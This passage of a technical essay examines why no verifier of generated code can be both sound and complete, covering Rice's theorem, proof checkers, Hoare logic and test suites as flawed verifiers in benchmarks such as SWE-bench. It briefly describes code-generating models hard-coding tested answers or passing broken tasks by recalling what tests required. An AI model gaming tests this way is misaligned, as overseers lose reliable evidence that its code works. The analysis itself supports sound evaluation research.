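The proof shows that the verifier makes a mistake somewhere, but not where. To find one, we can write a program that consults the verifier about itself. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses a program of this kind, which looks like this for the prime task:

```
def contrary(n):
    if v(x, the text of contrary) == 1:
        return n == 3
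    return slow(n)
```

A standard technique lets a program reproduce its own text. If the verifier accepts `contrary`, the program behaves like `return n == 3`, so the verifier has accepted an incorrect program. If the verifier rejects it, the program behaves like `slow`, so the verifier has rejected a correct program.

Someone who knows that the verifier is sound can therefore conclude that it rejects `contrary` and that `contrary` is correct. The paper concludes from arguments like this that an AI system that is accurate and trusted cannot match human reasoning at the task. But the human's advantage comes entirely from knowing that the verifier is sound. A second verifier given the same fact could also accept `contrary`, but it would then give the wrong verdict on a different program.

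Every sound verifier rejects infinitely many correct programs. If it rejected only finitely many, adding a list of them to the verifier would make it both sound and complete, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, every complete verifier accepts infinitely many incorrect programs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) similarly proves, under its assumptions, that every sound guard that screens a language model's output blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

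### Verifiers that answer "don't know"

Cousot and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for their verifiers, which answer "true" or "?". Such a verifier receives a program $P$ and an assertion $a$, such as "the program never returns a number above 10". They write $\gamma(a)$ for the set of programs that satisfy $a$, so $\gamma(a)$ corresponds to $Y_x$. A verifier is precise if it is both sound and complete:

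$$V(P,a) = \text{true} \iff P \in \gamma(a)$$

By their theorem, if all the assertions in a set $A$ are about input-output behavior, a sound, nontrivial and monotone verifier is precise if and only if every assertion in $A$ holds for all programs or for none. A verifier is nontrivial if it can prove something about each program, and monotone if, whenever it proves an assertion, it also proves every weaker one. For example, a monotone verifier that proves that a program's results never exceed 5 also proves that they never exceed 10.

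The impossibility half of the theorem follows from Rice's result. A precise verifier that always finishes would decide membership in every $\gamma(a)$, and an algorithm can do that only if each $\gamma(a)$ contains all programs or none. The verifier cannot avoid this by answering "?", because answering "?" about a true assertion makes it incomplete.

The two extra conditions matter in the other half. Suppose the only assertion is one that every program satisfies. The verifier that always answers "?" isn't precise, because it fails to prove this assertion. Nontriviality excludes this verifier. Now suppose there are two such assertions, differing only in name, and the verifier proves one but never the other. This verifier is nontrivial but still not precise, and monotonicity excludes it.

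A related lemma shows that no sound but incomplete verifier is the best possible. If $V$ is incomplete, there is a program $Q$ that satisfies some assertion $b$ although $V(Q,b)$ is "?". Define a new verifier that answers "true" for this one pair and otherwise agrees with $V$:

$$V'(P,a) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } P = Q \text{ and } a = b \\ V(P,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The new verifier is still sound, still always finishes, and proves one more true assertion. It is also incomplete, so the same step can be repeated indefinitely. The lemma guarantees only that a better verifier exists. To build it, someone has to find $Q$ and establish that it satisfies $b$.

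The paper also compares verifiers with analyzers, which receive only the program and must produce an assertion themselves. Any analyzer can serve as a verifier if we check whether its result implies the assertion in question. A reasonable verifier can be turned into an equally powerful analyzer when there are finitely many assertions, but not always when there are infinitely many.

Cousot and colleagues' example uses the assertions "the program halts on input 0 within n steps", one for each n, plus an assertion that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of these by running the program for n steps. It is also precise, which is consistent with the theorem because the number of steps is not part of a program's input-output behavior. The verifier's task is easier than an equally powerful analyzer's because the verifier is given n. The analyzer would have to find the exact number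 of steps or determine that the program never halts, and would therefore solve the halting problem.

### Verdicts that may never come

The first premise requires the verifier to always return a verdict. If a verifier can instead search without a time limit, then for some tasks it can detect every incorrect program.

Suppose we can check whether any output is right for its input, as we can for the prime task. Under partial correctness, a wrong program returns a wrong result for at least one permitted input. To find that input, the verifier can run the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. A run that never ends doesn't block the others, so the search eventually reaches the wrong result. If the program is right, the search goes on forever. Computer scientists call a question semi-decidable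 if a procedure can confirm every "yes" but may never answer when the truth is "no". Under partial correctness, whether a program is wrong is therefore semi-decidable.

Under total correctness, a program is also wrong if it runs forever on some input, and running it for a finite time cannot show this. If only 100 inputs are permitted, a search can instead confirm correct programs by waiting until all 100 runs end with the right result.

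With infinitely many inputs, total correctness allows neither kind of search. The program `t` with a correct `g` is wrong exactly when M never halts. A search that confirmed every wrong program could therefore confirm that M never halts. If M does halt, we can find that out by running it. Doing both at once would solve the halting problem, so the search is impossible. For the right programs, we need a different construction:

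```
def u(n):
    run M on w for at most n steps
    if M has halted: return not slow(n)
    return slow(n)
```

`u` is a correct prime test if M never halts, but if M halts after k steps, `u` is wrong for every n ≥ k. A search that confirmed every correct program could again confirm that M never halts.

The table below summarizes what a search can do for a task whose outputs we can check. The last two rows cover programs we already know always finish, so partial and total correctness are the same for them.

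| Standard | Permitted inputs | Can a search confirm every right program? | Can a search confirm every wrong program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correctness | any number | no | yes |
| Total correctness | finitely many | yes | no |
| Total correctness | infinitely many | no | no |
| Programs that always finish | finitely many | yes | yes |
| Programs that always finish | infinitely many | no | yes |

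A practical verifier can limit its search time and answer "right", "wrong" or "don't know". *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) studies this arrangement for the question of whether a program halts. A three-way tester must be correct whenever it answers "yes" or "no", and its hard instances are those for which it answers "I don't know".

One of Valmari's testers runs a program for up to $9^{9^n}$ steps, where n is the combined size of the program and its input. It answers "yes" if the program stops and "no" if the program returns to an earlier state, since it will then loop forever. Like every tester, it still has infinitely many hard instances. But no instance is hard for all testers, because there is always a tester that stores the right answer to that instance.

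Abstaining lets a verifier avoid false verdicts but leaves some programs undecided. The same is true of systems that use randomness. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, if an AI system always finishes and meets the paper's calibration condition, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

A user who needs a yes or no can treat the third verdict, "don't know", as rejection, which makes the verifier sound, or as acceptance, which makes it complete.

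### Restricted programs and restricted properties

The second premise was that the language is Turing-complete. One way to drop this premise is to use a language in which every program finishes, for instance by requiring each loop to fix its number of passes before it starts. This isn't enough when there are infinitely many inputs, as the last row of the table indicates. Such a language can express the program `u`, which always finishes, yet no algorithm can decide whether `u` is a correct prime test. Rice proved a similar result, extending the original theorem to functions that always return a value and to the still more restricted primitive recursive functions.

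Limiting both the inputs and the running time makes the question decidable, because running the program on every input up to the time limit answers it. Whether this is practical depends on the number of inputs. At a microsecond per run, testing every 32-bit number takes about 72 minutes, while testing every 64-bit number takes about 585,000 years. Model checkers explore all the states a system can reach, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* lists finite-state model checking among the methods that can still provide guarantees.

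We can also limit the length of the programs. There are finitely many programs of up to a million characters, so each problem has a finite list of correct ones. A verifier that looked programs up in this list would be sound and complete for programs up to that length. Language models have a maximum output length, so in principle the theorem does not exclude a perfect verifier for the code that a particular model can write. But nobody has the list, and no single algorithm can produce it for every maximum length. Such an algorithm would contradict the theorem, because it could decide whether any program is correct by producing the list for that program's length.

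The third premise is that only input-output behavior matters. But many useful requirements are about a program's text, such as having at most 50 lines, avoiding `eval` or following the language's type rules. An algorithm can check such requirements exactly by reading the program. Even the exact match, which accepted only the text of `slow`, is sound and complete if the task is to reproduce that text. However, a program can meet all these requirements and still give wrong answers.

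Adding a textual requirement to a behavioral one usually doesn't make a sound and complete verifier possible either. Python without `eval` is still Turing-complete, so no verifier can accept all and only the programs that correctly test for primes and avoid `eval`. Cousot and colleagues mention Asperti's extension of Rice's theorem, which covers some requirements that combine a program's behavior with its running time.

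The fourth premise excludes only tasks that every program solves, for which a verifier can always accept, and tasks that no program solves, for which it can always reject.

### Programs that come with proofs

A more promising approach is to have the generator submit a proof along with the program, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. Checking is mechanical because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Yin observes that proof checking is decidable, which makes completeness possible for restricted classes of problems but not for all problems.

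*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) defines a proof checker $C_T(\varphi, \pi)$ for a theory $T$, such as one based on the usual axioms of arithmetic. The checker returns 1 if $\pi$ is a valid proof of the statement $\varphi$ in $T$, and 0 otherwise. A verifier can use it to accept only programs that come with a valid proof that they solve the problem. This verifier is sound if $T$ proves only true statements.

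This verifier still rejects a correct program submitted without a proof or with an invalid one. In Verus and Dafny, annotations help the tool find a proof, and Wilf and colleagues describe adding them as converting a rejected program $p$ into an accepted program $p'$. We might therefore replace completeness with a weaker requirement, that every correct program have some proof that would get it accepted.

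Proofs don't achieve this in general either. A proof is a finite text, so a computer can go through all possible texts in order of length and keep the valid proofs that some program solves $x$. This search finds every provably right program. If every right program had a proof, the search would confirm every right program. The table shows that no such search exists under partial correctness, or under total correctness with infinitely many inputs, so in those cases some right program has no proof in $T$.

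A stronger theory may prove this program correct, but the argument then applies to the stronger theory, as long as a computer can check its proofs. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* reaches a similar conclusion about proving that an AI system's output complies with a policy. It measures a case's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Under a mild assumption, compliant cases can be arbitrarily complex, and no fixed verifier of this kind can certify them all.

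Total correctness with finitely many inputs is the exception, because every correct program then has a proof, which is a complete record of its runs on all the permitted inputs. If the verifier is sound and n is between 1 and 100, `contrary`, the program that any verifier misjudges, also has such a proof. The verifier rejects `contrary` when given only the program, but a proof checker can accept it when also given the record.

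### Relative completeness

A correct program may have no proof because the rules for reasoning about programs are missing something, or for another reason. *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification* (Cook, 1978) separates these possibilities for a small language with assignments, conditionals, loops and non-recursive procedures.

The statements to prove have the form $P\{A\}Q$, which means that if $P$ is true before program $A$ runs, then either $A$ never finishes or $Q$ is true afterward. This property is called partial correctness. The proof rules, which go back to Tony Hoare, break a program into its parts. For example, to prove something about a loop, we find an invariant, a statement that each pass of the loop preserves. If a loop tests whether i divides n for i = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stops at the first divisor, a suitable invariant is that no number from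 2 to i − 1 divides n.

Cook first proved that the rules are sound. Published rules for procedure calls usually had technical errors, including those in earlier versions of Cook's own paper. Cook discovered some of these errors while trying to prove soundness.

The system is incomplete, however. The statement $\text{true}\{A\}\text{false}$ is true exactly when $A$ never finishes, whatever values it starts with. A computer can list all the provable statements, but it can't list all the programs that never finish, so some true statements of this form have no proof.

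Winskel's *Completeness of the Hoare rules* gives a second argument, which traces the difficulty to arithmetic. The program `skip` does nothing, so the statement $\text{true}\{\texttt{skip}\}Q$ is true exactly when $Q$ is always true, and $Q$ can be any statement of arithmetic. A complete system for proving programs correct would therefore also be complete for arithmetic, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no system with mechanically checkable proofs is.

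In Cook's system, arithmetic enters through a single rule, which lets us conclude $P\{A\}Q$ from a proof of $R\{A\}S$ if $P$ implies $R$ and $S$ implies $Q$. These two implications are statements about numbers and contain no program. Cook supposed that an oracle could tell us which such implications are true. Every true statement $P\{A\}Q$ would then have a proof, as long as the assertion language is expressive enough. This property is called relative completeness.

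The language is "expressive" if, for every starting condition $P$ and every program $A$, it can describe exactly the values that the variables can have when $A$ finishes. Otherwise it might be unable to express the invariant that a loop needs. An expressive language can always express a suitable invariant, namely that the current values can arise from permitted starting values after some finite number of passes. This is true before the first pass, and each further pass preserves it. When the loop ends, the invariant implies $Q$ if the original statement was true.

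The language of arithmetic with addition and multiplication is expressive, but no algorithm can replace the oracle that decides which of its statements are true. An algorithm can decide this if the language has only addition, but then the language is no longer expressive. By Cook's theorem, if a true statement about one of these programs has no proof in an expressive language, the reason is that some true statement of arithmetic can't be proved, so adding more rules about loops or assignments wouldn't help.

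### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a general verifier that is both sound and complete, but it doesn't determine which property a verifier must lack. For example, a sound verifier wrongly rejects the program `contrary`, while a complete verifier wrongly accepts it. A designer can choose which kind of mistake to rule out, or can end up with a verifier that makes both kinds.

The theorem also gives no error rate. Every sound verifier rejects infinitely many correct programs, but these might be nearly all correct programs or a negligible fraction of them. Researchers have studied this question for the halting problem, and the answer depends heavily on the programming language.

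Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines, simple idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. In their model, the tape is infinite in only one direction, and the machine's head starts at the end. If we pick a machine with many states at random, its head initially moves left and right like a random walk and almost certainly falls off the end of the tape before the machine repeats a state. A simple algorithm can detect this, so it decides whether the machine halts for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

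That result is not very reassuring, since the machines are easy to judge only because they fail immediately. The result also depends on the tape having an end. For tapes that are infinite in both directions, Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that some positive share of the machines is easy to judge. About 13.5% of them, for example, contain no instruction to halt.

Valmari shows how arbitrary such figures can be by inventing SpaciousC++, a language identical to C++ except that a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Almost all programs in this language are trivial to judge, although it can express everything that C++ can. But if a language lets programs end with a densely packed block of raw data, every three-way tester fails on a fixed positive share of programs once the programs are long enough. (C++ doesn't meet this condition.) Bienvenu, Desfontaines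 and Shen (2015) explain in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* that the choice of language doesn't affect whether the halting problem is decidable, but strongly affects how often an algorithm can solve it.

None of these results shows how often a verifier will be wrong about code from a language model, because they weight all programs of a given size equally and a model's output is nothing like a random sample of those programs. Finding that error rate requires measuring it on generated code.

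Finally, the theorem doesn't prevent a generator from finding solutions that a sound verifier accepts. Completeness requires the verifier to accept every right program for every problem. Someone who just wants working code needs only one per problem:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}\;\; \exists y \in Y_x \quad v(x,y) = 1$$

The exact match satisfies this weaker demand for the prime task even though it rejects every right program but one.

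A complete verifier must accept every correct program, but a generator can avoid programs that are hard to verify. For example, a prime test might first search for positive whole numbers a, b and c, none larger than n, and an exponent k from 3 to n such that $a^k + b^k = c^k$. If it finds them, it returns the wrong answer, and otherwise it runs a simpler test, `slow`. This program is correct, but only because of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. A generator can leave out the pointless search and submit `slow`, which is much easier to prove correct.

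Wilf and colleagues measured how often a model meets the weaker demand. One of their benchmarks has 78 programming tasks with specifications for Verus. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these specifications without showing it any human-written solutions. On average, a single attempt passed the verifier 36.8% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts passed 53.7% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model didn't find a program and annotations that Verus would accept. The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the benchmark includes proofs for its tasks. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive programming tasks for Verus, points to a similar obstacle. Once models can reliably write code that Verus can parse, much of the remaining difficulty is the reasoning needed for the proof.

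There are also problems for which no correct program has a proof of correctness. Let $T$ be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. Suppose a specification requires, under total correctness, that a program return 1 on every input if $T$ is consistent and 0 on every input if it is not. A formal specification can express this because the consistency of $T$ amounts to the statement that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in $T$.

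Since $T$ is consistent, the one-line program `return 1` is correct. But suppose that $T$ could prove that some program $y$ meets the specification. Any right program returns 1 on input 0, and $T$ can prove this too, by going through the run step by step. From these two facts, $T$ could conclude that $T$ is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Winskel also describes, rules this out: a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So no right program for this problem has a proof in $T$, however the generator writes it. (Under partial correctness, an endless loop would be a provable solution.)

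Anyone who trusts proofs in $T$ already assumes that $T$ is consistent, and would therefore agree that `return 1` is correct. If they add this assumption to $T$ as a new axiom, the stronger theory can prove that `return 1` is correct. But if they rewrite the specification to refer to the stronger theory, that theory cannot prove any solution correct.

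## Test suites as verifiers

A test suite is the usual verifier for generated code. It is almost always unsound and often incomplete, although people commonly believe it is complete.

Wilf and colleagues treat a suite $T$ as a verifier that returns 1 if a program passes every test in $T$ and 0 otherwise. Its accepted set for problem $x$ is

$$Z^T_x = \{\, y \in \mathcal{Y} \mid y \text{ passes every test in } T \,\}$$

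Each test has an input $i$ and an assertion $c$, which is a condition the program's result must meet. For a function that checks whether a number is prime, a test might have the input 3 and the assertion that the result is True.

### Hard-coding the tested inputs

Suppose a suite tests a prime function on 3, 4 and 5. A program can pass by storing the three expected answers:

```
def table(n):
    answers = {3: True, 4: False, 5: True}
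    return answers.get(n, False)
```

`table` gives the same results as `return n in (3, 5)`, the wrong program that passed these three tests earlier.

A program can also pass while being wrong about only one number:

```
def almost(n):
    if n == 1000003: return False
    return slow(n)
```

The function `almost` tests whether a number is prime. It wrongly reports that the prime 1,000,003 is composite but is correct on every other input, so it passes every correct test suite that doesn't include 1,000,003.

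By the same argument, any test suite is unsound if it accepts at least one program and doesn't test some permitted input for which some result would be wrong. The accepted program can be changed to return a wrong result on that input and otherwise behave as before. The new program is unacceptable, but it still passes because no test runs it on that input.

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues separate two limits on testing. A test suite checks only finitely many inputs, and Rice's theorem applies to tests as it does to any algorithm. The first limit doesn't depend on the halting problem, so it remains even if every program finishes quickly.

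We can also count how much a small suite leaves open. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign True or False to the numbers from 1 to 100, and only one of them is right for the prime task. Three correct tests leave 2⁹⁷ assignments, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹. Each further test halves the number, so 99 tests still leave two, one of which is wrong. (Hardly any of these assignments correspond to a program that anyone would write, which is why small suites are useful at all.)

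With all 100 tests, only the right assignment is left. Testing every permitted input is sound if each assertion allows only correct results and the program's result depends only on its input. The second condition fails if, for example, a program counts its calls and starts returning wrong answers on the 101st. In real software, the result may also depend on files, the clock or the timing of other processes.

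Untested inputs cause false acceptances in practice too. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django, in which Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the reference patch, the fix that the project adopted, converts the password to a string first. The original tests use only string passwords, so 25 patches from coding agents pass without the conversion, although they fail when the password is an integer. Whether these patches are wrong depends on whether Django has to support integer passwords, which the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention.

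### The chance of missing a bug

The hard-coding argument shows that some wrong program passes, but not how easily a typical wrong program does. Amrollahi and colleagues give a simple model. Suppose someone draws $k$ test inputs independently from some distribution, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the program is wrong about an input drawn this way. Each test misses the bug with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, so the probability that they all miss it is

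$$(1 - \varepsilon)^k$$

If the program is wrong on one input in 10,000, then $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, and 1,000 tests have about a 90.5% chance of missing the bug. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests.

In the model, test inputs are random, but programmers choose them deliberately. The program `buggy` gives a wrong answer only for the input 1, so 100 random tests on the numbers from 1 to 100 would miss the bug 37% of the time. A tester who always tries the smallest permitted number finds it with one test. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that well-chosen tests raise the effective value of $\varepsilon$ for known kinds of bugs.

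Deliberately chosen test inputs can also make $\varepsilon$ zero. Java's standard binary search computed the middle of a range as (lo + hi) / 2, which overflows when the sum is too large for a machine integer. The bug survived for nearly a decade because nobody tested a large enough array, and more tests on smaller arrays would not have found it.

The model also assumes that the program is independent of the tests. `table` is wrong for 23 of the numbers from 1 to 100, and 20 random tests would miss this only about 0.5% of the time. But `table` always passes the three tests whose answers it stores. The same problem can arise less obviously when a code-generating model sees the tests or is rewarded in training for passing them.

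The formula gives the probability that a program with a certain bug passes. The probability that a passing program has a bug also depends on what fraction of the programs had bugs to begin with.

### When a suite is complete

A test suite is complete, meaning that every correct program passes it, only if every assertion follows from the problem. Many people accept that tests are unsound but assume that they are complete. Amrollahi and colleagues, for example, call test-passing code "a strict superset of correct code".

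With a precondition $P$ and a postcondition $Q$, a test with input $i$ and assertion $c$ follows from the problem if

$$P(i) \;\land\; \forall o\; \big(Q(i,o) \Rightarrow c(o)\big)$$

A test suite is complete if every acceptable program passes it. This holds when every test uses a permitted input, every assertion allows all correct results for its input, and the tests run reliably.

A test can reject a correct program if it uses an input the task doesn't permit or doesn't accept every correct output. Suppose the task is to check whether a positive number is prime, and a test expects False for −7. A correct program may do anything on −7, including crash, so it can fail this test. If the task is instead to return any prime greater than 10, a test that requires 11 rejects a correct program that returns 13.

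Some assertions check details other than the program's result. The test script that looked for `is_prime` rejected a correct program because it used a different name. Yu and colleagues describe a similar test for the astronomy library Astropy. The issue is about a misleading error message, and the test compares the new message word for word with the one in the reference patch, so a patch with an equally clear message in different words would fail.

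### Flawed tests in SWE-bench

The way people build benchmarks makes such assertions likely. Each SWE-bench problem comes from a pull request (a proposed code change) that fixed an issue in an open-source project. The model sees the issue and the code, but not the project's tests, which the benchmark uses as the verifier. The model's solution must pass both the tests that failed before the fix and those that already passed. Since the developers wrote the new tests to check one particular fix, these tests can depend on its details.

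SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove problems with unfair tests. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In the February 2026 audit described earlier, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems. The 82 problems that they found seriously flawed (59.4%) fall into three groups:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Too narrow: the tests enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% |
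| Too wide: the tests check behavior that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

The tests that import `get_annotation` are too narrow. The issue only requires pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to take Python's type hints into account. A patch can do that without a function of that name.

One task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that check for more than its description asks. The original pull request fixed three issues with one function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

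The 82 flawed problems would be 16.4% of the benchmark even if the remaining 362 had no flaws. The audit was also unlikely to find many false acceptances, because it started from problems that a model often failed, and tests that check too little tend to make a problem look solved.

False rejections don't affect all models equally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. When tests require an unstated detail, a model trained on the project's history can pass where an equally capable model without that training fails.

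OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated from these results that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

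This audit also measured how often tests cover too little and let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose this label more often than any other. The figure from the agent review was 4.1%.

Models appear to pass many broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Tests with low coverage explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model must have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

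### What happens when we add tests

The natural response to a false acceptance is to add a test that catches it. If $T'$ contains all the tests in $T$ and some new ones, a program has to pass more tests to be accepted, so

$$Z^{T'}_x \subseteq Z^{T}_x$$

Adding tests to a suite can only shrink the set of programs it accepts. The new tests may reject more wrong programs, which reduces false acceptances, but they may also reject correct ones. They avoid these false rejections only if every new assertion follows from the problem's requirements.

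*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and benchmarks and found that additional tests can expose missed faults but also reject valid alternatives.

In one large example, Yu and colleagues used a language model to strengthen the test suites of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. The model first reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes new tests. It then loosens any assertions that seem tied to the reference patch, and adds tests for relevant lines of code that no test has run yet.

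In the second stage, the model writes mutants, altered versions of the reference patch meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the reference. If a wrong mutant passes the strengthened suite, the model writes a test to catch it. If a mutant equivalent to the reference fails, the model loosens the test it failed.

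The mutants contributed more than the extra coverage did. The first batch of new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering more lines raised this to 198 tasks, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. Running a faulty line doesn't reveal the fault unless an assertion checks its effect.

The new suites rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

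Some of these rejections are clearly right. In one Django issue, a button for saving a copy of an object was supposed to depend on the permission to add objects, not the permission to change them. An agent's patch required both permissions, and it passed the original tests because none of them covered a user who could add objects but not change them. The researchers classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

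But the reference patch is the only correct program that the new tests are certain to accept. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests were specific to that patch. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary data. The reference patch shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, which the issue didn't ask for, and a new test required the text to be no longer than that. Any patch that fixed the crash but displayed more text would have failed.

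The researchers corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating the figure of 2,184. Without those tasks, the new suites still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, so most of the effect remains. But it depends on the researchers' judgment that the tests for the other 447 tasks are fair, and that judgment can be debatable, as the integer password shows.

### Tests written by coding agents

Coding agents also write their own tests and use them to decide whether a patch is finished. A common way to evaluate these tests is to check that they fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch, which shows only that they can distinguish these two programs.

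Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used many more programs in *SWEPATCHTEST*. Their benchmark has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches by coding agents. Of these patches, 27,749 pass the official tests and 54,830 fail. An agent writes a test suite for each issue, and the researchers run it on every patch for that task. The table gives four of their twelve configurations. In the last column, a task counts only if the suite passes the check with the reference patch, accepts every correct patch and rejects every wrong one.

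| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% |

The suites from GPT-5.6-sol reject the most wrong patches, but they accept only about half of the correct ones. An agent that relied on such a suite would often discard or rewrite a correct patch.

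GPT-5.6-sol's suites pass the usual check with the reference patch on 59.29% of the tasks, but they classify every sampled patch correctly on only 57 tasks (9.21%). The suites for those 57 tasks are sound and complete for the sampled patches, which average about 133 per task. They are almost certainly still unsound for the set of all programs, by the hard-coding argument.

One of GPT-5.6-sol's suites makes both kinds of mistake on a single task. The task is to fix a bug that keeps the web server Caddy from starting when its `default_bind` setting lists several addresses. The suite doesn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepts a patch that fails the official tests. It also requires an error when the list is empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejects a patch that passes them. The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty list.

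In this example, it isn't obvious that the official tests are right and the agent's tests are wrong. Throughout the benchmark, "correct" means only that a patch passes the official tests, so any errors in those tests affect the results. Lu and colleagues tried to limit this effect by having a language model score the official tests and reviewing the outcome themselves. The scoring removed 270 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (37%), close to the share OpenAI's engineers found broken. Lu and colleagues also left out tasks for which agents consistently wrote tests that passed the usual check, so the results describe relatively hard tasks.

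### Timeouts and unstable tests

A correct program can fail its tests even if every assertion follows from the problem. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. A correct program can also exceed a time limit just because the machine is busy. Some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code.

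SWE-bench counts a patch as successful only if every test passes, so a timeout or a chance failure becomes a rejection. Small failure rates add up. Suppose each of $m$ tests fails by chance with probability $f$, independently of the others. A correct program then passes the whole suite with probability

$$(1 - f)^m$$

If each test fails by chance once in 1,000 runs and the suite has 1,000 tests, a correct program passes the whole suite only 37% of the time. The chance of missing a rare bug follows a formula of the same form, so adding tests makes a suite more likely to catch the bug but also more likely to reject a correct program by accident.

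Rerunning failed tests reduces these false rejections but can introduce false acceptances. Some real bugs appear only on some runs, for example when two processes change the same data at the same time. If one successful run is enough to pass, the verifier may accept a program with such a bug.

Lu and colleagues record each outcome as a pass, a stable failure, or unresolved, which covers timeouts and results that keep changing. An unresolved run counts as neither accepting nor rejecting a patch. The agents' suites may therefore have failed to accept some correct patches because the suites didn't run properly, rather than because an assertion was wrong.

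The test harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results, can also cause false acceptances. Wu and colleagues describe a study that reran patches from early automatic repair systems and found that some harnesses had checked only a weak substitute for the program's output. In the PHP setup, the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

### Whether an adequate test set exists

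The hard-coding argument applies to a suite that is fixed before the tester sees the program. In the 1970s, researchers also studied testers who read the program first and choose tests to suit it. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a test set reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. A program that passes every test in a set that is reliable for it must therefore be correct.

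Every program has a finite reliable test set. If the program returns a wrong result somewhere, one input that exposes the error is enough, such as 1,000,003 for `almost`. If the program is correct, any set is reliable, even the empty one. Finding a reliable set is difficult without already knowing whether the program is correct, and Howden proved that no algorithm can produce one for every program.

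The program `u`, used earlier to illustrate the limits of searching for correct programs, shows why. It always finishes, and it is a correct prime test exactly when a machine M never halts. If an algorithm could produce a reliable test set for `u`, we could run `u` on that set and check the results to find out whether M halts.

A year earlier, Goodenough and Gerhart had proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that suitable tests can show that a program has no errors. Their theorem concerns criteria for choosing test sets, such as "pick any three numbers". A criterion is reliable for a program if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of these sets reveals it. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one of these sets is correct. An error would make the program fail some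 other set, and reliability rules out different verdicts.

The theorem helps only if we can show that a criterion has both properties. Goodenough and Gerhart show by example that running every statement, or even every path, usually isn't enough. A single test with the input 3, for instance, runs all the code in `return n == 3` and finds nothing wrong. The survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) cites Howden for the conclusion that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid in general. It reports that research turned to practical approximations after this result.

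We can conclude more from tests if we know something about the program in advance. Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, use a definition they trace to Budd and Angluin. Given a program and a set of alternatives to it, a test set is adequate if every alternative that isn't equivalent to the program gives a different result from it on at least one test. If one of the alternatives is correct, the program is correct exactly when it passes all the tests.

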